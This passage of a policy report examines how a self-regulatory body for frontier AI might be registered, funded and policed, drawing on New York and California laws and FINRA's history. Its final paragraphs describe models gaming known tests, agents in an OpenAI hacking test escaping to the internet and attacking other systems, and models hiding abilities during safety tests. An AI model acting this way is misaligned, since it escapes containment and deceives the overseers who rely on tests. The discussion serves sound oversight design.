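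Without such partners, registration has modest benefits. It gives officials a list of the firms in the business, information about who owns them and a person to call when something goes wrong. A false or incomplete form is also an easy violation to prove, because showing that a company hid an owner takes no expert evidence about AI. If the law forbids unregistered business, officials also have some power over how a firm behaves, because they can threaten to withdraw its registration.

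A register cannot show whether a firm's statements about itself are true. A firm that never files stays off the register until someone looks for it. Customers may also mistake registration for a sign of quality, when it proves only that the firm submitted a form. Withdrawing a firm's registration is no substitute for inspection, because someone must discover the misconduct first.

### New York's register of developers

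The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. Developers file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The governor signed the act's final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

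The duty applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The law exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI.

A statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts who can answer officials' questions. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model's owner changes or the information changes materially. The company also pays a share of the office's costs. The statutory list includes nothing about the models themselves, such as how many the company has, what they can do or how it tested them. But the office can ask for more, because it prescribes the form and can write regulations.

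The rule on owners is much stricter for private companies. They must name everyone who holds at least 5 per cent, or did so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is listed on a stock exchange, the company must name only holders of 50 per cent or more, and many listed companies have none. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore disclose far less to the office after listing, although federal securities law requires large shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves.

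The penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. A full year of penalties would cost $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. The office will also publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Because customers and journalists could see the list, a prominent laboratory might mind being absent from it more than paying the fine. But the Act does not provide for removing a developer from the register for bad conduct, so the office cannot use registration to control how developers behave.

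The Act regulates developers mainly through its other duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must normally send the office a summary every three months of the risks from internal use of its models. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The state attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks these rules for much larger sums, but New York has not created a staff of inspectors.

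### California's auditors and verifiers

California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and its two new laws of September 2026 cover the people who would check those frameworks. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit must be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

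Registration is easy because the law sets no entrance test. The auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in no more than 500 words and an account of the standards it applies. Auditors must put their registration number on all their advertising, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Clients will probably see the number more often than the disclaimer, and some will read the number as a mark of approval.

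The standards of conduct are more demanding. Auditors may not audit systems they helped to build, and they may not discuss employment with the company during the audit. Someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. For licensed accountants, the state's accountancy board handles the investigation. After giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, the agency can remove the auditor from the register. Removal ends the auditor's right to do this work, so AB 1405 has the kind of sanction that New York's register lacks.

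*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Applicants must show their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses if the amount does not depend on the result. An earlier version would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not include it.

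Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 expressly rules out making an audit a condition of developing or deploying AI in California. It offers a small incentive to get one, because an audit to a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if a company is sued over harm from its AI.

Demand for audits may come from elsewhere. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, says Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California's laws were only the first step towards audit requirements. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to make independent testing compulsory and let the state shut models down in an emergency. Random Lengths News reports that he had already ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws. If the legislature follows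 his recommendations, the registers will supply the auditors for a much stricter system.

SAFA also plans to set qualifications for auditors. SB 813 directs the state to consider existing standards, including those of standards bodies and AI developers, so SAFA's criteria could influence California's if SAFA publishes them first. That would give companies without a statute of their own a valuable route to official recognition, and let the developers help decide who may verify their work.

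### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has privately shown members of Congress a draft bill that would also require evaluators to register, but with the US Commerce Department. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* carries a Reuters story based on Politico's report of 16 October. The evaluators would periodically assess covered developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay them, as in California, as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

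Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours from the end of their assessment to tell the department. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents begins when the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. An evaluator under Anthropic's bill could find such a risk in the first week of a long assessment and not have to report it until 72 hours after the assessment ended, so the bill would work better if the 72 hours began when the evaluator found the risk.

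To halt a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and the bill would prohibit every other federal agency from suspending one. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

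Under these rules, Commerce would have struggled to obtain the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. It would have needed to persuade a judge that a way around Fable 5's safeguards threatened imminent disaster, even though Anthropic claimed that weaker models could do the same things. A court hearing would protect developers against arbitrary orders, but it would also delay action in an emergency, and the standard of proof is high enough that a judge might have to refuse an order even when the evidence was worrying.

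Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It is unclear whether New York's register would survive. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

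### Where to draw the line

New York's test combines training computation with revenue. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which its draft bill builds on, would apply to a developer of very large models if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts. Thomas would initially use only a computation threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

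Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice matters. A large laboratory has trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, has $20 billion in revenue and spends $10 billion on research. A start-up has used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and spends $1.2 billion a year on research, but has sold nothing. An independent foreign company has used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $150 million, spends $600 million on research and lets anyone download its models. For Anthropic's test, the table assumes that 10²⁶ operations count as "very large".

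| Test | Large laboratory | Start-up without revenue | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | Covered | Covered | Covered, if officials can establish the figure |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| More than $1 billion in research spending | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| New York: computation and revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
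| Anthropic: computation, plus revenue or research | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Revenue is the weakest of the three measures because it shows whether a company can afford to comply, but little about how dangerous its models are. Companies that can pay for a training run of this size don't need much protection from paperwork, and Thomas argues that the cost of taking part in an SRO is tiny compared with the cost of the computation. New York also uses the previous year's revenue, so if the start-up released its model in February and earned $2 billion by December, it would not have to register until the following January. Counting affiliates' revenue helps because it covers a laboratory that has no sales but belongs to a rich group. The foreign company would also be covered if it had a rich parent company.

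Under the RAISE Act, the start-up must, as a frontier developer, publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it does not have to register. The office could therefore receive an emergency report from a company for which it has no contact on file. The Act's section on civil penalties mentions only large frontier developers, so the start-up might not be fined for failing to report.

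Research spending is a better sign of ambition, and a threshold based on it would cover the start-up. But the start-up could fall below the threshold by cutting its spending slightly, and accountants have some freedom in deciding what counts as research. Officials would also struggle to check the accounts of a private company abroad.

Computation covers all three companies and is the hardest measure to escape by rearranging a business, but, as Google acknowledges, it is a crude guide to danger. A test of dangerous capabilities would be more accurate, but someone would have to examine a model before knowing whether its developer had to submit to examination. It makes sense to use a computation threshold to decide who registers, because registration is cheap and a few unnecessary filings do little harm. Capability tests could then decide which models need expensive checks before release.

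### Who sets the threshold

Existing members could benefit from a high registration threshold, which would keep smaller companies from voting on the rules, or from a low one, which would impose compliance costs on start-ups that might become rivals. Thomas would therefore have the supervisor set the threshold, with the SRO giving only expert advice. The supervisor could also designate individual companies that had clearly structured themselves to avoid the rules.

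The precedent of older SROs supports his position. The CFTC, not the NFA, decided when swap dealers and pool operators had to join, and securities law defines which businesses count as brokers. Google, by contrast, is willing to leave that decision to FARO, and SAFA would write its own benchmarks. Because no agency would sit above SAFA, its members would decide how far their own regulation extends, and outsiders would have nowhere to appeal.

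### Foreign and open-weight models

Thomas wants foreign developers to obey the SRO's rules without joining it, so they would have no votes or board seats. One reason is that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive tests in cybersecurity and biology. The other is that Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on rules for the American market. He points out that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not write.

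For foreign models whose weights stay secret, Thomas would regulate the American companies that provide access. A cloud host or reseller could not offer such a model until the SRO had certified that the American version complied with its rules. Like NFA Bylaw 1101, this rule would bind a business within reach of American law and so put pressure on one outside it. Thomas would put the ban in a statute, which would avoid the competition problem that SAFA would face if it imposed the ban itself.

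Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate because their developers may have no American business to lose. Thomas would therefore make the companies that deploy them in the United States responsible for compliance. The supervisor could keep a registry of approved open-weight models and test them at public expense, so that companies did not each have to pay for the same test. Companies could deploy only registered models and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned a model in a way that weakened its safeguards or increased its dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for a new test.

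This registry would do more than New York's, because a model would have to pass a test to be listed. The attestation is less reliable, because fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and a company that had adapted a model for customer service might not know whether this had happened. The company would need to test its own version, which would bring back much of the cost the public registry was meant to save.

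Thomas accepts that no scheme will stop a determined person from using a foreign model. He defends his plan by arguing that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. This argument is plausible for ordinary failures and attacks on company systems, but less convincing for biological weapons, his main example of irreversible harm. Someone who wanted to make one could download a model and run it on private or rented machines without filing an attestation.

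In the long run, Thomas favours Google's idea of reciprocity, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. The home country would reach the developer before it published the weights, after which no one can prevent their spread. But this depends on trust between governments. An American supervisor, for example, would have to accept a Chinese test of a Chinese model.

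## Fees, budgets and dependence on the largest members

A body that only keeps a register needs a small staff and a database, and modest fixed fees can pay for both. A body that tests frontier models also needs highly paid engineers and a lot of computing power, and it has to fund them from perhaps a dozen companies. If one or two of those companies pay most of the bill, their departure could damage the body, so they can influence it by threatening to leave.

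### How existing bodies raise their money

FINRA expects to spend $1.224 billion on operations in 2026 and another $140 million on projects such as new technology, according to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). About two-thirds of the operating budget pays for inspecting firms, watching the markets and bringing disciplinary cases. President Trump has proposed $2.08 billion for the SEC, which supervises FINRA, in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026). FINRA's operating budget is about three-fifths of that amount, so Thomas overstated it in his April article when he called it almost as large as the SEC's.

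Four charges bring in most of FINRA's income:

| Charge | Basis | Collected in 2025 | Budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross income assessment | The firm's revenue in the previous year, excluding commodities | $524.6 million | $576.5 million |
| Trading activity fee | The firm's trades | $508.5 million | $438.6 million |
| Personnel assessment | The number of registered brokers | $123.0 million | $147.1 million |
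| Registration fees | Registrations, fingerprinting, disclosures and departures | $101.6 million | $124.9 million |

The first three charges came to $1.156 billion in 2025. FINRA's firms earned $776.8 billion that year, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*, so the charges were about 0.15 per cent of that total. Small firms pay a higher personnel charge per broker than large ones do.

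FINRA's board, which includes representatives of member firms and the public, approves the budget. The board must also approve any fee change and file it with the SEC, which publishes the proposal for comment.

The MSRB, which has no inspectors to pay, is far smaller. Its board approved a budget of $48.0 million for the year that began in October 2026 (MSRB, 2026). For the year before, it planned to spend $46.2 million and employ 117 people, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025). It budgeted $27.1 million for computer systems and public market data, but only $6.1 million for writing rules and studying the market.

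Most of the MSRB's income comes from charges on business. In 2026 dealers pay 1.63 cents for every $1,000 of new bonds they underwrite, 0.59 cents for every $1,000 they trade and 61 cents for each trade. Firms that advise local governments pay $1,130 for each qualified adviser. Fees for joining and staying on the register bring in about $1.4 million, or 4 per cent of planned revenue. As at FINRA, the board approves the budget, and fee changes go through the SEC.

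New York's state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The legislature and the governor approve that budget, so the developers that must share the costs of the office implementing the act have no vote on it.

It is unclear how the state will divide the $10.4 million among developers. One possible model is a law, published on CounselStack, under which the same department charges insurers for their supervision in proportion to the premiums they collect. If ten developers split the amount equally, each would pay about $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue that every developer must exceed.

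### What the fees pay for

A fee can cover the cost of a register, pay for inspection or discourage newcomers. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists fees for the first two purposes separately. Registration and renewal fees brought in $101.7 million and mainly cover the cost of processing records in the Central Registration Depository. Assessments on firms' income and staff brought in $647.6 million and support inspection, rule-writing and enforcement. Firms therefore paid more than six times as much for supervision as for registration, even without counting the trading fee.

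The cost of a register depends on how many files it holds, so a fixed fee for each firm or person is reasonable. Inspection costs depend on what the firms do, so for AI, a charge for each model tested would match them most closely. But that charge would give developers a reason to submit fewer models or to call a new model a minor update. A charge based on revenue avoids this problem, although a company with high sales and one simple model would pay for tests of its rivals' more dangerous ones.

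New York funds testing separately from its register. A new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers. That is more than five times the sum set aside for the Act, though some of it may pay for buildings and equipment that last for years. With this money, New York can start testing models without waiting for developers to pay.

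Federal rules forbid futures associations to use dues to keep out competitors, and no regulator lists this as a purpose of its fees. The warning sign is a flat fee far above the cost of processing a new member's application. FINRA's minimum annual fee is only $1,200, according to The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (2026), which can hardly deter anyone who can afford to open a brokerage.

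### Fines as income

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. FINRA's financial accounts show $77.6 million because they also count profits that offenders had to give up. Even the larger figure is less than 5 per cent of FINRA's revenue.

A regulator that keeps the fines it imposes has a financial reason to impose more of them. FINRA has several rules to limit this conflict. It assumes in its operating budget that it will collect no fines, and it does not consider fines when it sets pay. It also keeps fine money in separate accounts, and the board or its finance committee must approve every use. FINRA can spend the money on one-off projects that improve oversight or compliance, education and training, projects needed to meet new legal, regulatory or audit requirements, or rebuilding depleted reserves.

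These rules do more to protect individual cases than to remove the institution's financial interest in fines. In 2025 FINRA had $84.9 million of spending that qualified for fine money, $10.7 million more than it had imposed in fines. It paid the difference from its reserves and operating surplus. Another $10 million in fines would therefore have saved FINRA $10 million of its own money, though no employee would have earned more. The MSRB goes further and budgets for $500,000 a year from fines for breaking its rules, which other regulators enforce.

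The problem would be greater for an AI body, because one fine on a large developer could equal a substantial part of the body's annual budget. Thomas suggests that the law creating the body could deal with the conflict. The simplest rule would send all fines to the US Treasury. The body would then have to pay for its investigations out of ordinary fees, but FINRA already plans its budget on that basis.

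### A $200 million example

FINRA spent $1.138 billion on pay and benefits in 2025, when its staff fell from about 4,200 to 3,700. That is roughly $300,000 per employee, including the cost of a voluntary buyout. By Thomas's benchmark of $1 million per head, an AI body would need more than three times as much for each of its technical staff.

A body that employed 100 technical staff at Thomas's rate of $1 million a year each, and spent the same amount again on computing and everything else, would have a budget of $200 million a year. In this example, it has five members, which pay in proportion to their revenue. The staff count, the other spending and the members' shares are illustrative assumptions.

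| Member | Share of revenue | Annual fee | Budget left if this member leaves | Fee if A leaves and the others make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $80 million | $120 million | None |
| B | 35% | $70 million | $130 million | $116.7 million |
| C | 15% | $30 million | $170 million | $50 million |
| D | 7% | $14 million | $186 million | $23.3 million |
| E | 3% | $6 million | $194 million | $10 million |

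If A left, the other four would each have to pay two-thirds more to keep the budget at $200 million. B's bill would rise by almost $47 million, which might persuade B to leave too. C, D and E would then have to pay four times their original fees. Alternatively, the body could cut its budget to $120 million. With the same division of spending, it could afford 60 technical staff instead of 100, and A would still release models that nobody at the body had tested.

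In a voluntary body such as SAFA, A could exert pressure without leaving, by raising the possibility shortly before a vote on the budget or a decision about one of its models. Compulsory membership removes most of this power, because a company that left would have to stop doing business. Many of its customers would probably move to the remaining members, whose revenue and fees would then rise. But all five companies would still save money if the body had a smaller budget, and A would save $8 million from a 10 per cent cut.

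Equal fees would reduce the dependence on A. Each member would pay $40 million, so losing any one of them would cost the body a fifth of its budget instead of up to two-fifths. But E's fee would rise from $6 million to $40 million. Without outside funding, a body with so few members can't be both fair to its smallest member and financially independent of its largest.

Members could also lend the body computing power instead of paying for it. That would reduce the cash the body needs, but a departing member would take its machines with it, and testers would not want to examine a company's model on computers the company controls.

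FINRA is much less exposed because it has about 3,200 member firms. The average firm paid about $360,000 in the three main regulatory charges in 2025, or 0.03 per cent of the total. The largest brokers pay far more, but even a firm that paid 100 times the average would contribute only about 3 per cent, the same share as E. The Washington Examiner article argues that an SRO could use members' payments to build up testing capacity without waiting for Congress to fund it each year. That is a real advantage, but a body with only a handful of members would instead depend on the companies it tests.

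### Four ways to protect the budget

Congress could write the fee formula into the law that creates the body. Companies would then have no say in how to divide the costs, and a developer that refused to pay would be breaking the law. New York's insurance formula sets each company's share by law, while the total follows the department's costs. A fixed dollar amount would be worse, because the cost of testing could outgrow it within a year or two.

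A funding formula that rests only on a regulator's approval is less secure. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that regulators use to follow trading in American stocks and options. SROs were to pay one-third of the cost and the industry two-thirds. A federal appeals court struck the formula down in July 2025, and the SEC did not approve a replacement until March 2026. The replacement expires in 2028. FINRA and the other SROs had already lent money to build the database, and FINRA has recorded an allowance of $31.5 million in case its share is not fully repaid.

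The MSRB sets its main fees for several years at a time. Its current schedule runs from 2026 to 2029, and the MSRB normally limits changes in these rates to 15 per cent a year. Under a four-year commitment, A would still owe $240 million if it left the AI body after the first year. A private body might have to sue A for the money, whereas a statute could make the debt easier to collect. However, a limit on increases could leave the AI body short of money. If its budget could grow by no more than 15 per cent a year, it would reach only about $304 million after three years, and the cost of testing might rise much faster.

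Long-term fee schedules can also bring in too much money. Busy bond markets left the MSRB with more than $23 million in surplus reserves, so it is giving dealers a 45 per cent credit on their market charges in 2026 and 2027. FINRA approved $150 million in rebates for similar reasons. AI companies' revenue can change even faster than trading does, so a body that charged them a fixed percentage of revenue would need a rule for returning any surplus. Otherwise its budget would depend on how well its members' products sold rather than on how much testing they needed.

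A reserve gives the body time to respond when a member leaves. FINRA aims to hold at least a year's expenditure in reserve and had $2.3 billion at the end of 2025. The MSRB's target is about $30 million, or roughly eight months of spending, and under its *Funding Policy* it aims to keep the balance within 20 per cent of that target. In the example, a reserve of $200 million would cover the loss of A's fees for two and a half years.

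FINRA's reserve came mainly from the sale of its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange between 2000 and 2006. An AI body would have no similar asset to sell. It could build a $200 million reserve by charging its members an extra 20 per cent for five years, but it would be most vulnerable during those years. In the spring of 2026, FINRA borrowed $120 million to cover its costs until members paid their annual assessments, which it bills in April. A body with five members should collect its fees in advance and in instalments, so that one late payment does not leave it unable to pay its staff.

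#### A levy on computing

Thomas's April plan relied on fees from AI laboratories. By July he preferred a levy on the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas argues that this levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American machines, and that no single developer would have as much influence over the budget. The SRO would propose its budget and the supervisor would approve it. The statute would set a minimum and maximum for the levy as a percentage of spending on computing.

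The levy could be very small. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. A $200 million budget is about 0.03 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, because capital spending includes land, buildings and equipment abroad, and Thomas doesn't fully define which spending he would charge. If the levy applied to only a tenth of the sum, the rate would still be below 0.3 per cent.

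The minimum and maximum levy rates would protect the budget less than they seem to. If the law allowed a levy of 0.02 to 0.05 per cent, the body could raise between $145 million and $363 million at 2026 levels of spending. If spending then fell by half, the body could raise at most about $181 million, which is less than it needs in the example. A minimum in dollars would protect the budget better, and a reserve would still be useful.

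A levy on computing would also have to cover the computers that companies own and use themselves. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so a charge on sales of computing power would miss much of their work and fall on developers that rent. A few very large companies would still pay most of the levy. They would have less power over the body than A does in the example, because the law would oblige them to pay and their customers would bear much of the cost. But they could still lobby Congress for a lower rate.

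The body could further reduce its dependence on its largest members by selling services. FINRA earned 17 per cent of its operating revenue in 2025 from work for other regulators. An AI body could test models for states or for foreign governments that lack their own laboratories. This business would take years to build and would work only if the buyers trusted the tests.

### Fees and small developers

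Large companies can more easily afford a fee that would hurt a small rival, so they may be willing to support an expensive regulator. Thomas takes this concern seriously for small brokerages but thinks it matters less for AI, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power.

The figures in the example mostly support him. E's $6 million fee would be 0.6 per cent of a $1 billion training budget. A start-up that spends $1.2 billion a year on research but has no revenue would pay nothing under a formula based on revenue alone, so the body would need a minimum fee or a second measure of size. A flat fee of $40 million would take 3.3 per cent of the start-up's research budget. That probably wouldn't stop it from training a model, but the same fee would be a much lighter burden for a company with $20 billion in sales. Under Thomas's levy of 0.03 per cent, the start-up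 would pay only about $300,000 on a computing bill of $1 billion.

His reply holds only while every company covered by the body's rules spends this much. If cheaper computing let a developer train a covered model for $50 million, a $6 million fee would add 12 per cent to the cost. The supervisor would then have to raise the threshold for membership or reduce the fee for small developers. Thomas also leaves out the harm caused by delays. A start-up with six months of cash left could pay a modest fee but might not survive a three-month queue for a test, while a company such as Google could keep selling its existing models. A larger testing staff would shorten the queue, so small developers could lose more from an underfunded body than from a somewhat higher fee.

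## How a body finds out about violations

A registry learns about a company mainly from the forms the company files. FINRA also inspects its members, demands documents and testimony, watches the markets and receives reports from firms, customers and informants. These methods cover one another's gaps, since a firm that deceives an inspector may still draw a customer complaint or leave traces in the trading data. AI developers do much of their riskiest work on their own computers before any customer is involved, so a body that regulates them would have less evidence from outside the company.

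### Routine examinations

FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, enough to examine the average member about once every three years. Federal law generally requires a first examination within six months of a firm's admission. Until 2026 the longest gap between later examinations was four years, but it is now six for some lower-risk firms. Reese, FINRA's head of examinations, writes in *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency* that the longer gap frees staff to deal with larger risks.

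FINRA scores each member firm in 11 categories, including fraud, cybersecurity, money laundering and the protection of customers' assets. Analysts estimate how risky the firm's business is, then adjust for how well the firm controls the risk. A weighted average of the scores gives the firm a rating from low to high, which helps determine how often inspectors visit and what they examine.

Firms supply some of the data behind the scores, so a firm that conceals a dangerous line of business can receive a low score and therefore fewer and narrower examinations. Since early 2026 FINRA has also told firms in which quarter to expect an examination. The notice gives firms time to assemble their records, but a dishonest firm can also use that time to alter them.

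FINRA also conducts "cause" examinations, which start from a specific suspicion. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) lists customer complaints, anonymous tips and SEC referrals among the triggers. FINRA counted more than 6,500 cause examinations and investigations in 2025, including those still open at year-end, so it follows up suspicions far more often than it makes routine visits.

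A self-regulatory body with a dozen AI developers as members could keep inspectors at every firm. It would still have to choose which of the thousands of experiments, training runs and internal uses of models to examine, and it would depend on the companies to tell it that these exist.

### Demands for documents and testimony

FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, so it relies on Rule 8210, which the SEC has called the "heart of the self-regulatory system" for securities. Under the rule, FINRA's staff can copy a member firm's books, require written answers and make its employees testify under oath. FINRA's *Information and Testimony Requests* explains that the rule also covers documents a firm does not hold but has the right or ability to obtain.

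A firm risks a fine, suspension or expulsion if it refuses to answer, or if it gives an incomplete answer and fails to correct it promptly. Firms can ask for more time, object to a request that is too broad and withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. An employee who receives a personal request must answer FINRA directly, even if the employer already has the documents.

The rule works less well when the evidence belongs to another company. Allen Stanford used a brokerage that belonged to FINRA to sell about $7.2 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit issued by his offshore bank. In January 2008 FINRA's inspectors asked the brokerage what the bank had invested in. The brokerage argued that the bank was a separate legal entity, and when the inspectors asked again in August, it sent only advertising material. The inspectors then questioned former employees and, in January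 2009, searched six branches at once without warning. They passed the results to the SEC, which sued Stanford the next month.

An AI developer could raise the same objection. It may train a model on a cloud company's machines, hire contractors to test it and keep the weights in a subsidiary. A rule for AI would have to cover these businesses too, or at least require developers to have contracts that give access to the businesses' records. SAFA could demand documents only from companies that had agreed to provide them.

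The Cato Institute would have a federal agency make or promptly review any demand for compulsory disclosure and any decision to suspend a release. This would protect companies from speculative demands by a body in which their rivals have a say. But even during a short review, software agents can do a great deal of damage and a company could delete records. One compromise would require companies to preserve records immediately and hand them over once the agency had approved the demand.

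### Surveillance, self-reporting and tips

In 2025, FINRA's computers processed an average of 884.9 billion market events, such as orders and trades, each day. The 2024 average was 716 billion, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. The software looks for manipulation across 35 stock and options exchanges. In 2025 FINRA referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. A regulator can run surveillance without prior suspicion, and a broker cannot easily falsify the data because the exchange and the other party to the trade have their own records.

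Firms must also report on themselves. FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements* gives them up to 30 days to report events such as a criminal charge, another regulator's finding or a customer's written allegation of theft. A firm must also report its own conclusion that it broke the rules, if the violation had a wide impact or came from a serious failure of its systems. The 30 days begin when the firm knows or should have known of the event, so a firm can't extend the deadline by refusing to look.

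Many firms do not look hard enough for violations. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting*, inspectors have found brokers who never passed on customers' complaints because they did not know they had to, and firms that did not regularly check their staff's email.

FINRA received about 15,000 investor complaints in 2025. Complaints and tips can reveal what a firm has hidden from everyone else, but only if the regulator acts on them. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources. In one, a five-page letter, the SEC's Fort Worth office called the returns "too good to be true". The regulator's Dallas office cut its inquiry short because staff doubted that the certificates legally counted as securities. It did not send the letter to headquarters until December 2008, and the regulator had no database where one person could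 see all the warnings together.

### What FINRA missed at Madoff's firm

Bernard Madoff ran a respected brokerage and, through the same company, a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Investors lost an estimated $64 billion. FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* acknowledges that FINRA and its predecessor had examined the brokerage at least every other year for two decades.

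The last routine examination was in early 2007. One inspector spent 78.5 hours on it, including a week at the firm, and mostly checked the firm's capital and bond trades. He found that the firm had understated its capital of more than $543 million by $7,201.68 and had reported some bond trades late or incorrectly. FINRA sent the firm a letter of caution.

Madoff told the inspector that the firm had no customers. He provided statements for the brokerage's bank accounts but not for the account that held investors' money. He also showed the inspector two floors of offices but not a third, where he ran the fraud. Bowsher and colleagues point out that a capital check confirms whether the assets in a firm's books exist. It cannot reveal an account the firm has left out of its books.

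The best clue was a registration form in a database that FINRA ran. The SEC had made Madoff's firm register as an investment adviser in 2006, and the firm reported on the form that it managed about $17 billion for 23 clients. Madoff actually had thousands of clients, but even the false figure contradicted his claim to have none. The inspector did not have access to the database, and his instructions did not tell him to check it.

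FINRA had another chance to detect Madoff's fraud when it inspected Cohmad, a small brokerage that shared his offices. Madoff's firm paid Cohmad monthly "brokerage fees", which should have varied with the number of trades. In each of eight months in 2005, the fee was exactly $581,150.17. The payments were rewards for bringing in investors. FINRA's inspectors asked what the money was for but did not ask for documents to support the answer.

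The SEC, a public agency, also failed to detect Madoff's fraud. It received complaints that he was running a Ponzi scheme, examined his firm and closed its investigation without telling FINRA about it. The SEC's inspector general later found that checking the trading volume on clients' statements would probably have exposed the fictitious trades.

FINRA's review recommended that inspectors stop relying almost entirely on what firms tell them, and instead confirm data with banks and auditors and compare the different forms that each firm files. It also recommended that FINRA create a fraud unit, shift staff from low-risk routine visits to cause examinations, and send difficult legal questions to lawyers. The reviewers asked Congress to let FINRA regulate investment advisers too. This request for more power deserves some scepticism because they sat on FINRA's board. Their criticism of FINRA's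 inspections is more persuasive, since it embarrassed the organisation they helped run.

### Testing models before release

For AI, the closest equivalent of a routine examination is a pre-deployment test. Testers need access to the model, a lot of computing power and enough time to investigate surprising results. To measure what the model can do, they also need a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. The Council proposes multi-year agreements that tie funding to access, including access to models that a company uses only internally.

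A company that knows the questions in advance can train its model to answer them well. The model's score then improves, but it may still give dangerous answers to similar questions that aren't on the test. This can also happen by accident if a published test ends up in the training data. Hassabis would therefore keep the tests hidden from the companies.

To keep its test questions secret from developers, the body would have to run the model on its own machines or replace the questions after each use, because a developer can record any questions sent to a model on its servers. Thomas proposes lending developers' engineers to the committees that draft the rules. Neither these engineers nor board members from the industry should see the questions. Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to show that it failed because of a faulty test. The body could let an independent expert review disputed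 questions, and it could publish questions it no longer uses.

Even a hidden test can fail if the model recognises that it is taking one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Some of them got onto the internet, read the test's published paper and code, and kept attacking other systems because they wrongly believed that the right answer alone would not earn full marks. These agents were trying to get higher scores, but a model that reasoned in the same way about a safety test could behave well until the test was over or hide a dangerous ability. Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of this and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but for the comparison they would need records from inside the company.

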